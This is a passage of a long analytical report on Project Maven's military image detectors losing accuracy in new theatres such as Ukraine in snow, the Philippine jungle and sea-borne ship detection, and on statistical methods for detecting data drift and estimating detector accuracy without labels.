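In early 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Europe for the targeting cell that supported Ukraine. According to The Wire China's interview, the cell's unadapted detectors could not recognise tanks or pick out objects in snow. They also could not tell working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were useless for assessing the damage from earlier attacks. Manson says detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, then began to recover after the suppliers retrained the models on new imagery.

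These problems had different remedies. Snow changed the background, which is a case of covariate shift. Tanks were a new kind of target for a programme that had begun with Islamic State in mind. The trouble with wrecks may have come from the list of classes rather than from drift. If the list had an entry for "tank" but none for "destroyed tank", a model that marked a burnt-out hull as a tank was doing what its developers had trained it to do. The range of 10% to 30% combines all these problems and does not show how much each contributed.

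Experience in one new theatre apparently did not help in the next. According to Manson, models trained in the desert or in the Philippines quickly failed in Ukraine. Ukraine has snow, which does not appear in Philippine imagery.

Part of the poor start came from the network rather than from image recognition. In a radio interview, *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (Mosley, 2026), Manson describes delays that were often as long as eight seconds. Engineers eventually traced them to a network that sent data across the Atlantic, sometimes as many as four times. The network also lost some packets, which could contain crucial information. A soldier whose map showed no tank could not have known whether the detector had missed one or the network had lost the detection. Anyone who judged the models by what appeared on the screen would therefore have blamed them for some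 of the network's faults, and would later have credited retraining with some of the improvement that came from repairing the network.

The Economist's review reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after the deployment began.

### The 18th Airborne Corps figures

Bloomberg's February 2024 article compared the models with human analysts, but two summaries of it differ slightly. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, a Kyiv Independent article, reports that soldiers using various types of imaging data correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also gives 84% and 60% but describes them as results "in tests" and refers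 to objects rather than tanks. It omits the figure for snow but mentions that the training data was skewed towards deserts and that success rates fell elsewhere.

The 84% and 60% figures are therefore reasonably reliable as a record of what Bloomberg published. The 30% figure is less reliable because it appears in only one of the two summaries. It is at the top of the range that Manson later gave for Ukraine, but both come from her reporting, so they may well describe the same observation.

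The figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether they cover only tanks or all objects. Tanks are large, distinctively shaped and among the army's highest priorities on the ground, so a developer would put a lot of work into recognising them. If the 60% success rate is for tanks alone, the rates for trucks or artillery could be much lower, but if it is an average over all objects, the rate for tanks might be higher.

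*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives independent support for the effect of weather. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the same corps, along with Pentagon staff and contractors, between June 2023 and February 2024. Soldiers said they had seen an algorithm get worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they knew it could do better and got the developers to improve it. Probasco gives no numbers, but a model that "still worked" seems to have performed better than one that finds three tanks in ten. The soldiers may have been describing a different model or milder weather.

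### Detectors for Chinese ships

In 2023, Project Maven began a large effort to photograph Chinese vessels and train detectors to recognise them, this time collecting imagery of a likely theatre before a war rather than during one. Data was still hard to get. According to The Economist's review, when the team tried to build a model for hunting submarines, it found that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. The Navy resisted at first, but the team eventually got the data. It added hundreds of thousands of other inputs, including some from boat cameras, port cameras and infrared systems.

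The ship detectors were meant for drones. American planners expect China to jam radio links in a war over Taiwan, so a drone might have to recognise its target without help from a person. In their interview, Bateman and Manson discuss how the team reworked models previously used to find objects such as tanks in satellite images. The new versions sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. The team showed this to General Dan Caine, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the summer of 2025.

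A successful demonstration shows that a detector can recognise a destroyer under some conditions, but not how often it misses one or mistakes a freighter for one. Manson told The Wire China, without giving a percentage, that the project had run into many problems and that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data.

Some of the problems came from the camera. In another interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make the model lose track of a ship it was following. A boat with several lenses would cope better, so adding lenses might help more than retraining the model.

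The camera's low position must also make recognition harder, particularly for models that were first trained on satellite images. From two metres above the water, the horizon is about five kilometres away. At 15 kilometres, the curve of the Earth hides roughly the lowest eight metres of a ship, so the detector can use only the part above that.

Other difficulties were organisational. The models arrived late and were hard to fit to many different kinds of drone. The drone makers had their own image-recognition software and saw no need for Maven's. As Manson understands it, their software was trained on much less data, which is some reason to doubt it, but a test of both on the same ships would be better evidence. Automatic target recognition had not succeeded on these drones by the time of the interview with Bateman, partly for reasons that accuracy measurements would not capture.

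Some of the people Manson interviewed argue that a detector for a war at sea doesn't need to be very good, because a missile that misses a ship lands in water, while one that misses in a city can hit civilians. If commercial ships have had time to leave a declared war zone, nearly everything left belongs to the enemy, and the detector may only need to detect that something is there.

This argument depends on the zone really being empty of everyone else. Suppose a detector finds ships reliably but cannot tell one kind from another. If 90% of the ships in a zone are hostile, 90% of the ships it marks will be hostile. In a peacetime shipping lane where 2% of the ships are warships of interest, the same detector will be right 2% of the time. It would mark a fishing boat that stayed behind, or an American ship, as a target, which is why Manson adds that the US would have to be very careful of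 its own vessels.

### What a "success rate" measures

None of the percentages reported for the Philippines, Ukraine or the 18th Airborne Corps comes with a definition. "Success rate", "accuracy", "detection score" and "correctly identify" could each refer to recall, to precision or to the share of objects that received the right label. The fall from 70% to 30% has very different consequences in each case:

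| If the rate is | Afghanistan, 70% | Philippines, 30% | Effect on the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 30 of every 100 people missed | 70 of every 100 people missed | The screen looks calm, and most people never appear on it |
| Precision | 30 of every 100 detections false | 70 of every 100 detections false | Most of the boxes to check contain nothing of interest |
| Correct labels | 30 of every 100 objects given the wrong class | 70 of every 100 objects given the wrong class | Objects appear but under the wrong names |

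Manson's remark that the models "couldn't recognize anything" in the Philippines suggests a problem with recall or labelling, since low precision would mean false detections rather than a failure to recognize objects. "Correctly identify a tank 84% of the time" also sounds like a measure of recall or labelling. If so, the comparison with soldiers excludes false alarms, and a model that called every vehicle a tank would score 100%. Kraus's figure for Maven's early detections in Somalia concerns precision, so comparing it with the 70% for Afghanistan would not give a valid measure of progress.

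If the Philippine figures do measure precision, the jungle may not deserve all the blame. At 70% precision, a detector makes 7 correct detections for every 3 false ones, and at 30% it makes 3 for every 7. The ratio of correct to false detections has then fallen by a factor of

$$\frac{7/3}{3/7} = \frac{49}{9} \approx 5.4$$

As the previous section showed, this ratio depends on both the detector and how common targets are. Even if a detector performed exactly as well in the jungle as in the desert, its ratio would fall by the full reported amount if the odds of a patch of imagery containing a target were 5.4 times lower in the Philippines than in Afghanistan. Drones over forest could well film fewer people than drones over Afghan villages. It is more likely that both the detector's performance and the frequency of targets changed. Recall does not depend on how common people are, so if the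 figures measure recall, the models missed a much larger share of the people in the imagery.

The figure of ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine is easier to interpret because it is a direct count of errors, but precision can't be calculated from it without the number of correct detections. Around a dense column with 30 correctly marked vehicles per square kilometre, precision would be 75%. Over farmland with one correctly marked vehicle in every ten square kilometres, it would be about 1%. In both cases, an analyst searching an area ten kilometres by ten would have to deal with about 1,000 false detections, a number that is more useful than any of the percentages for planning how many analysts a unit needs.

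### Sample size and the human baseline

Small samples could distort these figures, and none of the accounts gives a sample size. If two groups of n pictures produce success rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, then the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If the soldiers' 84% and Maven's 60% were each based on 25 pictures, the soldiers would have got 21 right and Maven 15, and the margin of error would be about 24 points, as large as the gap itself. With 400 pictures each, the margin would shrink to 6 points and the soldiers' lead would be clear. The 40-point fall in the Philippines is more robust, because even 25 pictures from each country would give a margin of only about 25 points. The formula assumes that each picture is an independent trial, but a thousand consecutive frames of a man crossing a field are closer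 to a single trial than to a thousand.

The reported figures cannot show how much of the accuracy loss came from the green background, which is the explanation both accounts give. Chance aside, that would require images from Afghanistan and the Philippines that were alike in everything except the background, and there is no sign that anyone arranged this. Drones may have flown higher over one country than the other or carried different cameras, and people under trees are harder to see. The unit still suffered the reported loss, whatever its cause.

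The comparison with soldiers is also hard to interpret because it is unclear from either summary of Bloomberg's article whether the soldiers and the model looked at the same images. York's phrase "various types of imaging data" could mean that soldiers were able to check one kind of image against another, while each detector usually works on one kind. The soldiers may also have had more time. There is no human figure for snow, and comparing Maven's 30% in snow with the soldiers' 84% would be unfair because snow-covered tanks are harder for people to find too.

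Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure its models' accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with a published human score of 84%. The corps may have measured its own analysts after the Maven team failed to find a baseline, or the 84% may be an estimate from experience. Round numbers such as 60% and 30% would also be consistent with estimates.

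One comparison in the record did use the same footage for the analyst and the model. As American forces were about to launch a drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. According to The Economist's review, the analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later ran Maven on the video, it detected him in less than a second. The delay could have led to the shepherd's death, but this is a single case, and the team chose the video because a person had been slow to notice something. Videos in which the analyst was quick and the model missed the person would be just as informative. The review also doesn't report how many trees or rocks Maven marked as people in the footage.

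Maven's developers reasonably objected to all such contests because a model can search vast areas that no human team could cover, then pass what it finds to a person for checking. Finding 60% of the tanks in an area nobody would otherwise have searched is much better than finding none. The relevant comparison would be between analysts working with the model and the same number working without it, over the same area and for the same time. Such a test would measure both the time lost to false detections and the additional tanks found in places that unaided analysts never reached.

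### Evidence of improvement

Programme officials and users say Maven has become far more capable since these failures, and they have evidence for it. Kraus reports that by May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term chosen to avoid calling them targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Manson tells Mosley that the Americans urged the Ukrainians to hit an object that looked like an ordinary truck in the Ukrainians' own information. It turned out to be a mobile missile launcher. People on both sides told her that trust grew between them, which probably wouldn't have happened if the points had usually been wrong.

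Probasco found that in exercises, the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that large language models had then raised it to 5,000.

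These measures cover the whole system, including its people, its other intelligence feeds and its faster paperwork. If an analyst rejected nine false detections and passed on a correct tenth, the Ukrainians would still have received a valid point of interest. The system can therefore improve a great deal while its detectors improve only a little, and Manson's account of Ukraine to Hendrix suggests something similar. She says Maven still "wasn't good enough" there, but the US military could see that the Maven Smart System was very helpful. However, a senior commander who used the platform in 2023 gave it only a C-plus.

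The best evidence about the detectors themselves is that Ukrainian detection scores recovered after retraining, though the size of the recovery is not public. The new training images included the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, which must have helped the models detect tanks on other snowy roads. But if the testers scored the models on more pictures from that same road, the scores would have overstated their accuracy in the rest of Ukraine.

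Selection may also have raised the scores. According to The Economist's review, in 2021 and 2022 Maven went from more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Dropping the worst models benefits users and raises the average score, even if no model has improved. But when people choose the best of many models by their results on one set of images, some of the chosen models will have scored well partly by luck and will do worse on the next set. Testing the chosen models on new images would show how much their scores fall.

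The Maven percentages here all describe models from 2024 or earlier. Image recognition has advanced quickly, so the models in use in late 2026 are probably better, and it would be wrong to quote 30% as Maven's current accuracy in jungle or snow. But the tests in the previous section gave mixed results on whether newer and larger models lose less accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, and Manson's remarks about ship detectors show that accuracy was still a problem in 2026.

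By April 2026, Central Command had reported hitting more than 12,000 targets in the war with Iran, according to Manson. That total does not show how accurate the detectors were, because it includes fixed sites the military already knew about and excludes objects the detectors missed or mislabelled. Much of Iran is also dry and bare, more like the Middle Eastern terrain Maven's early models were trained on than a Philippine forest or Ukraine in winter. Good results in Iran would therefore be weak evidence of how the same models would perform in either of those places.

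## Detecting drift from the model's own data

Calculating precision or recall requires ground truth, which is scarce in the field. Reports confirming what a drone filmed may arrive days later or never. They usually cover only places that somebody chose to examine more closely or strike, mostly where the detector had already marked something. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe the lack of ground truth as a missing "test oracle", a reliable source of correct answers.

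In August 2022, staff of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) were asking how to equip fielded systems for continuous monitoring, according to the slides *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022). A later set, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), lists a software library that checks datasets for drift.

Without ground truth, a unit or developer can still monitor the images going into a detector and the detections coming out. They can also label a small sample of recent output. Each approach misses something:

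| What to monitor | What to compute | What raises the alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image statistics, such as terrain or brightness | Distance between the training and field distributions | The distance passes a set level | Changes that leave the chosen statistics alone |
| Learned features, taken from inside a neural network | A statistical test of field features against training features | A difference too large to be chance | Changes to small objects, and changes in what a label means |
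| Number and classes of detections | Detections per image, and the share in each class | The rate or shares leave their usual range | Misses and false detections that cancel out |
| Confidence scores | Average confidence or uncertainty | The model is less certain than on familiar images | Errors made with high confidence |
| A labelled sample of detections | Share of the sample that is correct | Fewer correct detections than chance would explain | Objects the detector never marked |

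### Image statistics and the population stability index

A common way to compare two sets of images is the population stability index (PSI), which Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, calls the dominant tool in industry. Somebody first sorts the images into bins, such as types of terrain. If p is the share of training images in a bin and q the share of recent field images, then

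$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{\text{bins}} (q-p)\,\ln\frac{q}{p}$$

Suppose that a detector's training images were 70% desert, 25% urban and 5% forest, and that its images in a new theatre are 10% desert, 20% urban and 70% forest:

| Terrain | p | q | q − p | ln(q/p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 | −1.95 | 1.17 |
| Urban | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Forest | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 2.64 | 1.72 |

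The products add up to about 2.9. By industry custom, a value below 0.10 means little change and a value of 0.25 or more means action is needed, so this value is more than eleven times that threshold.

Even so, the detector may not have lost any accuracy. If it finds 80% of vehicles on every kind of terrain, it will still find 80% in the new theatre. But if it finds 82% in the desert, 80% in towns and 40% in forest, its recall will fall from 79% to 52%, assuming vehicles are spread across the terrain in the same proportions as the images. The index is 2.9 in both cases because the calculation uses only the images. In the landmine test, detectors lost very different amounts of accuracy on the same American pictures, although an index based on the images would have been the same for every detector.

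A low index doesn't guarantee safety either. If snow covers the desert, the towns and the forest, the terrain shares stay the same and the index is zero. Adding brightness to the statistics would probably reveal the snow, but not a camouflage net over a tank a few dozen pixels in size.

Concept shift, a change in the right label for the same input, is harder still to detect this way. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a test on tabular data that gradually weakened the link between one input and the label. A standard distance measure stayed far below its alert level, apart from occasional alarms that also occurred without drift. Similarly, a civilian pickup may look the same after an army starts using it, even though its correct label has changed.

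### Sample size and false alarms

Ba points out that the usual alarm levels have no statistical basis, because the index also depends on the number of images and bins. The paper uses a correction published by Yurdakul and Naranjo. With n training images, m field images and r bins, and no drift, the quantity

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\text{PSI}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. For three bins, it exceeds 5.99 by chance one time in twenty. With 50 images in each set, that corresponds to an index of 0.24, so the customary 0.25 happens to be reasonable. With 10,000 in each set, it corresponds to 0.0012. An index of 0.05 would then be clear evidence of drift, although custom would call it "little change" and the drift might be too slight to matter.

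Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by running five monitoring methods for 30 simulated days on census data with no drift. With an alarm level of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, on about 12 with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more. Much of this is due to random sampling variation. With Singh's ten bins and a batch of 50, the PSI averages about 9/50, or 0.18, without drift, which is close to the alarm level.

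Military video needs even larger batches, because the formula treats nearly identical consecutive frames as independent images.

Monitoring many statistics at once also adds false alarms. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A stricter threshold for each test, such as 5% divided by 20, lowers that chance to about 5% but makes real drift harder to detect.

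Empty bins are another problem, because the formula would have divided by zero if the training set had contained no forest. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence for such cases. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it stays finite and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. In the terrain example, it is 0.30.

### Learned features

Terrain and brightness can help detect drift only if someone thought to measure them. A neural network's last layers reduce each image to a few hundred numbers, called features, before the network assigns a class. These features describe the image more broadly, and a monitoring program can compare those of field images with those of training images.

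DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a library for testing computer-vision models, describes several ways to detect drift. One is to train a second model to tell training images from field images. If it does no better than guessing, there is no sign of drift, and if it succeeds nearly every time, the two sets are very different. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), computes a distance between the features of the two sets. The program then mixes the images, splits them at random many times, and reports drift if few of the random splits produce a distance as large as the real one.

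With enough images, these tests can flag differences too small to matter. For one of its tests, DataEval therefore treats any batch of more than 75 images as if it had 75. The tests can also miss changes that matter when targets are small, because features that describe a whole image may hardly change when the vehicles in it do. Comparing features from around each detection may work better, but it would still leave out the vehicles the detector missed.

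Feature distances may not predict a loss of accuracy well. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that standard distances often fail to predict changes in accuracy when drift occurs naturally. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. The model performed consistently while the paper's drift measure stayed within the normal range, and less predictably outside it.

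A monitor that uses a long window can be slow to detect drift. In the same medical study, the researchers used a 30-day window and treated an official declaration of a state of emergency as the start of the drift. The monitor missed the drift in 27 of the 479 windows counted from the declaration, but in none of the 449 counted from 30 days later. The earliest windows still contained many images from before the change.

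### Detection rates and confidence scores

The simplest output to monitor is the number of detections. If a detector normally marks about 75 vehicles in a batch of imagery, and the vehicles appear independently, the count should almost always stay between about 49 and 101. But vehicles often travel in convoys, so real counts vary more, and the limits should come from past records of the same area.

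The number of detections can stay the same while the detector gets much worse. If 100 vehicles are present, 60 correct detections and 15 false ones give a count of 75. The count is also 75 with 30 correct detections and 45 false ones, but precision has halved from 80% to 40% and recall from 60% to 30%. The count can also fall when nothing is wrong with the detector, as in the earlier example of a quieter district. Comparing the share of each class has the same weakness, because the detector assigns the classes. If it starts to label trucks as tanks, the monitor will show more tanks even if the mix of vehicles hasn't changed.

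Confidence scores are more closely related to errors. A monitor can average them or calculate how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the classes. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If a detector gives "truck" 98% and two other classes 1% each, the entropy is 0.11. If it gives the three classes 40%, 35% and 25%, the entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

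DataEval's tutorial *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* applies this to an object detector pretrained on everyday photographs. The program calculates the entropy of every detection in two sets of 200 everyday photographs and uses the distance between the sets as a baseline for normal variation. A third set of everyday photographs was 0.20 times the baseline distance from the first and raised no alarm, while a set of 200 drone images taken over the sea was 3.43 times the baseline distance away and raised one. This was an easy test because the two kinds of picture have little in common, and the tutorial doesn't measure how much accuracy the detector lost on the drone images.

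Entropy has an advantage over image statistics because a change in lighting that doesn't affect the model's certainty won't raise an alarm. But according to DataEval, the method misses images on which the model is "certain, but wrong". If a detector labels jungle huts as trucks with a confidence of 0.95, its average confidence may even rise. It also gives no score to a vehicle it fails to detect.

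### Estimating accuracy without labels

An estimate of lost accuracy is more useful to a unit than a drift alarm. Deng and Zheng, in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020), proposed estimating accuracy from unlabelled images. Their method distorts a labelled set of images in many ways, measures the model's accuracy on each version, and learns how accuracy depends on that version's distance from the original set. It then measures the new, unlabelled images' distance from the original set and uses it to estimate the model's accuracy on them.

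*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to object detectors. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for the same object, keeps the one with the highest score and discards the others. The paper reports that the discarded boxes help to show whether the detector was right. A confident detection is probably correct when many of the boxes around it also have high scores. When a detection has a low score and the discarded boxes are in nearly the same place, the detector has probably marked something that isn't an object. A linear formula combines the two measures to estimate mean average precision.

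Yoo and colleagues tested four detectors on several public image collections, leaving out each collection in turn when fitting the formula. The formula's typical error was 4.6 points of mean average precision for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 9.3 and 6.0 for a formula based on average confidence. These errors are large given that true scores in the distorted test sets ranged only from about 0% to 40%, and they grew as the distortions became stronger. For one detector, the error in vehicle scores rose to about 10 points when the overlap requirement was 0.5, the level used in the landmine test. The method could probably reveal a collapse like those reported in the Philippines and Ukraine, but a loss of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from error in the estimate.

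Another option is to run two different detectors on the same imagery and compare their outputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe this comparison, called differential testing, as a way to find faults without knowing the right answers. On the American landmine pictures, RF-DETR-Large found far more of the mines than YOLOv12-Small, so the gap between their outputs would have been a useful warning. The comparison fails if both models make the same mistake, which is likely when they share training images.

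### Auditing a sample of detections

Labelling a small random sample of recent detections gives a direct measure of precision. Suppose that a detector's precision is normally 80% and that an analyst checks 50 detections a day. On average 40 are correct, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{50 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 2.8$$

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the count falls more than three standard deviations, or about 8.5, below the average. Here that means 31 or fewer correct detections. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm at different levels of precision:

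| True precision | Chance of an alarm on a given day | Average time to first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 0.25% | About 400 days |
| 70% | 14% | 7 days |
| 60% | 66% | 1.5 days |
| 50% | 97% | 1 day |

If precision falls to 60%, a daily check of 50 detections has about a two-in-three chance of raising the alarm. Smaller losses take longer to detect, but combining several days' results helps. If precision falls to 70%, seven separate daily checks have a 65% chance of raising at least one alarm, while a single three-sigma check on the week's 350 detections has a chance of about 93% for the same amount of labelling. However, a weekly check might not report a sudden collapse until the end of the week.

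The sample has to be random. If analysts check only the detections with the highest scores, or only those they plan to act on, they will overestimate the detector's general performance. They should also judge each object before seeing the detector's label, since it may influence them.

An alarm shows that precision has probably fallen, but it doesn't identify the cause. Vehicles may have become rarer, for example. The alarm would still be useful in that case, because analysts would be spending more of their time on false detections.

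An overall accuracy figure can also hide failures in particular conditions, such as snow at dusk. There are too many combinations of terrain, weather and altitude to label a large sample for each. Piratla proposes a statistical model that estimates accuracy for every combination in a list fixed in advance. When a combination has few labels, the estimate also uses results from similar combinations. The analysts could then spend their limited time on the conditions where the estimate is least certain.

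### Why the audit cannot reveal missed objects

The audit draws its sample from the detector's output, so it cannot include vehicles the detector missed. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 vehicles and adds 15 false detections. After a move to a new area, it finds 20 of 100 and adds 5. Precision is 80% in both places, so the analyst will still find about 40 correct detections in every 50, even though recall has fallen from 60% to 20%. D-FINE-XLarge would have passed such an audit, because its precision rose in the landmine test while its recall fell.

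Measuring recall requires a random sample of all the imagery, including pictures in which the detector found nothing. Analysts mark every object they can find in the sample, without seeing the detector's boxes. This is slow when targets are rare. If 50 of 10,000 image tiles contain a vehicle, a random sample of 1,000 tiles will include about five of those 50. If the detector found the vehicles in four of the five, its true recall could plausibly be from about 30% to 99%.

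Analysts can save time by checking more of the tiles where a candidate box scored just below the threshold, then adjusting the result for the uneven sampling. They still need to check some tiles with no candidates, because the detector may have missed a vehicle completely. A unit could also fly over its own vehicles, whose positions it knows, and count how many the detector finds. This would quickly measure recall on local terrain, but only for the unit's own vehicle types and the camouflage they carried.

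### Three tools compared on aerial images

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (November 2026), Almansour and Tonguz compared three open-source drift-detection tools: Alibi-Detect, NannyML and PyTorch-OOD. They trained three neural networks to classify aerial scenes from one public collection and tested them on two others, AID and UCMerced, using only the classes the collections shared. Accuracy fell for every network. The smallest, ResNet-18, dropped from 97% to 88% on AID and from 98% to 84% on UCMerced. ViT-B/16 dropped less, from 98% to 93% and from 99% to 91%.

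Alibi-Detect and NannyML compared learned features from windows of 16, 32 or 64 images with features from the original dataset. Larger windows generally made drift easier to detect. On UCMerced, with ResNet-18's features, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test detected the change consistently even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance rarely did so with small windows. Results also varied with the network and the dataset, so choosing a method based on a single experiment would be risky.

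The reported detection rate counts only windows of drifted images, so a tool that always raised an alarm would score 100%. Singh's test shows why false alarms matter too. In the same test, MMD with its default settings had the opposite problem, raising few false alarms but missing nearly all the drift Singh introduced.

PyTorch-OOD scores images one at a time, so it doesn't have to wait for a window to fill. With ResNet-18 on UCMerced, its methods separated familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately well, with results between 0.71 and 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scoring each image took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds. Averaging the scores of many images might give a better alarm for the whole stream, but it would mean waiting for those images to arrive.

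Almansour and Tonguz measured how long each method took to calculate its result, but not the time needed to collect the images and extract their features, which could be much longer. If a drone reaches a usefully different scene every ten seconds, a window of 16 images takes under three minutes to fill and a window of 64 takes nearly eleven. By then, the drone may already have searched the area that caused the alarm.

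### Portend and choosing an alarm in advance

No detection method works best everywhere, so developers need a way to choose one for a particular model. The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has released an open-source toolset called Portend to help them choose. *Enhancing Machine Learning Assurance with Portend*, by Hansen, Echeverría and colleagues, says the toolset simulates data drift and identifies suitable measures for detecting it once the model is in use.

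The approach builds on *Augur* (2022), a paper that shares three authors with Portend. It proposed studying how a model reacts to drift during development and using the results to choose which measures to monitor and where to set the alarms. For example, a developer could add more and more artificial haze to labelled drone images and record recall, average confidence and a brightness index at each step. If the lowest acceptable recall is 70%, and recall drops below that when average confidence falls to 0.6, then 0.6 is a sensible alarm level. If the brightness index has hardly changed by that point, the developer can drop it.

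Using simulation to set the alarm level ties it to a loss of accuracy instead of a customary number such as 0.25. Ferreira and colleagues make a related recommendation that developers judge monitors by how well they catch wrong predictions rather than how well they recognise unfamiliar data. The weakness of using simulation is that the alarm level depends on what the developer simulates. A developer who simulated only mild haze would learn little about a blizzard, and nobody can simulate an enemy vehicle they don't know about.

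### Bandwidth, classification and computing power

The checks a unit can use depend partly on where it runs them. An uncompressed high-definition colour frame takes up about 6 megabytes. The 512 features that ResNet-18 extracts from it take up about 2 kilobytes, and a count of images by terrain takes up only a few bytes. A drone with a weak radio link can therefore calculate image statistics or features on board and send only the results.

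An audit of precision also requires little data. Fifty cropped detections of 100 by 100 pixels take about 1.5 megabytes in total, a quarter of one full frame. But measuring recall from 1,000 random full frames means sending about 6 gigabytes before compression, so the check that could reveal missed objects is the hardest to carry out over a radio link. A drone can store the frames until it lands, but they are lost if it doesn't return or if someone wipes its drive, as the Navy did with its P-8 patrol aircraft. If an enemy is jamming the link, even a small drift alarm may not reach anyone until the drone lands.

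Computing power is limited too. Almansour and Tonguz ran their tests on a data-centre graphics processor with 14 gigabytes of memory, and many small drones carry much less. At 30 frames a second, a drone has 33 milliseconds for each frame. The slowest method in PyTorch-OOD would take 11% of that time even on the data-centre processor, and a slower processor might not leave enough time for the detector. Checking one frame every few seconds would solve much of this problem and lose little, since neighbouring frames are similar.

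Secrecy also makes drift harder to detect and diagnose. Comparing field images with training images requires some record of the training set, which may be classified. An enemy who captures a drone learns less if it carries only summary statistics, but even a list of terrain types and target classes could help them work out where the detector is weak. Classified field imagery also has to stay on cleared networks and with cleared people. A contractor without access might learn that an alarm had gone off but be unable to see the images that triggered it, and so could not tell whether the cause was a new kind of tank or a dirty lens.

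## How analysts and operators noticed failing models, and when they did not

The people who use a detector may notice that it is failing before drift-monitoring software does. An analyst who knows an area can often tell at a glance that the detector has labeled a boulder as a vehicle. Whether anyone notices a loss of accuracy depends on the kind of mistake the detector makes and on what else the analyst has time to look at.

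### Ways to notice a loss of accuracy

The simplest way for an analyst to notice a failing detector is to watch the same video. An analyst who sees a box around a rock, or a truck without a box, knows that the model has made a mistake. But this requires somebody to watch the whole frame, which is the work the Pentagon wanted detectors to reduce.

Analysts and operators can also catch a failing model by checking a second source, such as radar, an intercepted radio signal or a report from the ground. The source has to be independent, because two drones whose video goes through the same detector may well produce the same mistake. Older military technology needed such checks too. Manson told Hendrix about an American strike in Afghanistan in 2001 in which a targeting device ran out of battery. When it came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own location, and the missile hit the Americans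 who were using it. The new coordinates presumably looked as normal as the old ones, but comparing them with a map would have exposed the fault.

An analyst can also check a detector by counting objects by hand and comparing the results. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, reports that Maven estimated how many people were crowding Kabul's airfield during the 2021 evacuation. An analyst could check an estimate like that by counting the people in a few frames.

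Matching individual objects is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose an analyst marks 50 vehicles before seeing the detector's boxes, and the detector turns out to have marked 20 of them. Its recall is then roughly

$$\frac{\text{vehicles found by both}}{\text{vehicles found by the analyst}} = \frac{20}{50} = 40\%$$

This works even if the analyst misses some vehicles. But the recall estimate is too high if the same vehicles are hard for both the analyst and the detector to see. If another 50 vehicles stood under trees and neither found any of them, the true recall would be only 20%. Bloomberg's figures for soldiers and Maven may come from a similar comparison.

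Finally, a unit can learn what a strike hit. This can give the firmest evidence of whether the detector was right, but it comes too late for anyone the strike harmed. It also reveals almost nothing about objects the detector missed, because units don't fire at targets they don't know about.

### Why false detections are easier to notice than misses

False detections are easier for analysts to notice than missed objects, because a false detection puts a box on the screen that the analyst has to look at to decide what to do, while a missed object has no box to draw the analyst's attention.

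Suppose that 100 vehicles are present, and that a detector finds 60, misses 40 and adds 40 false detections. An analyst looks at every box and recognises 95% of the false ones. The analyst also has time to search 5% of the remaining imagery, and spots 80% of the missed vehicles in that part. The table shows what the analyst would notice on average, first normally and then after each kind of error doubles:

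| Situation | False detections | Noticed | Missed vehicles | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 | 38 | 40 | 1.6 |
| False detections double | 80 | 76 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Misses double | 40 | 38 | 80 | 3.2 |

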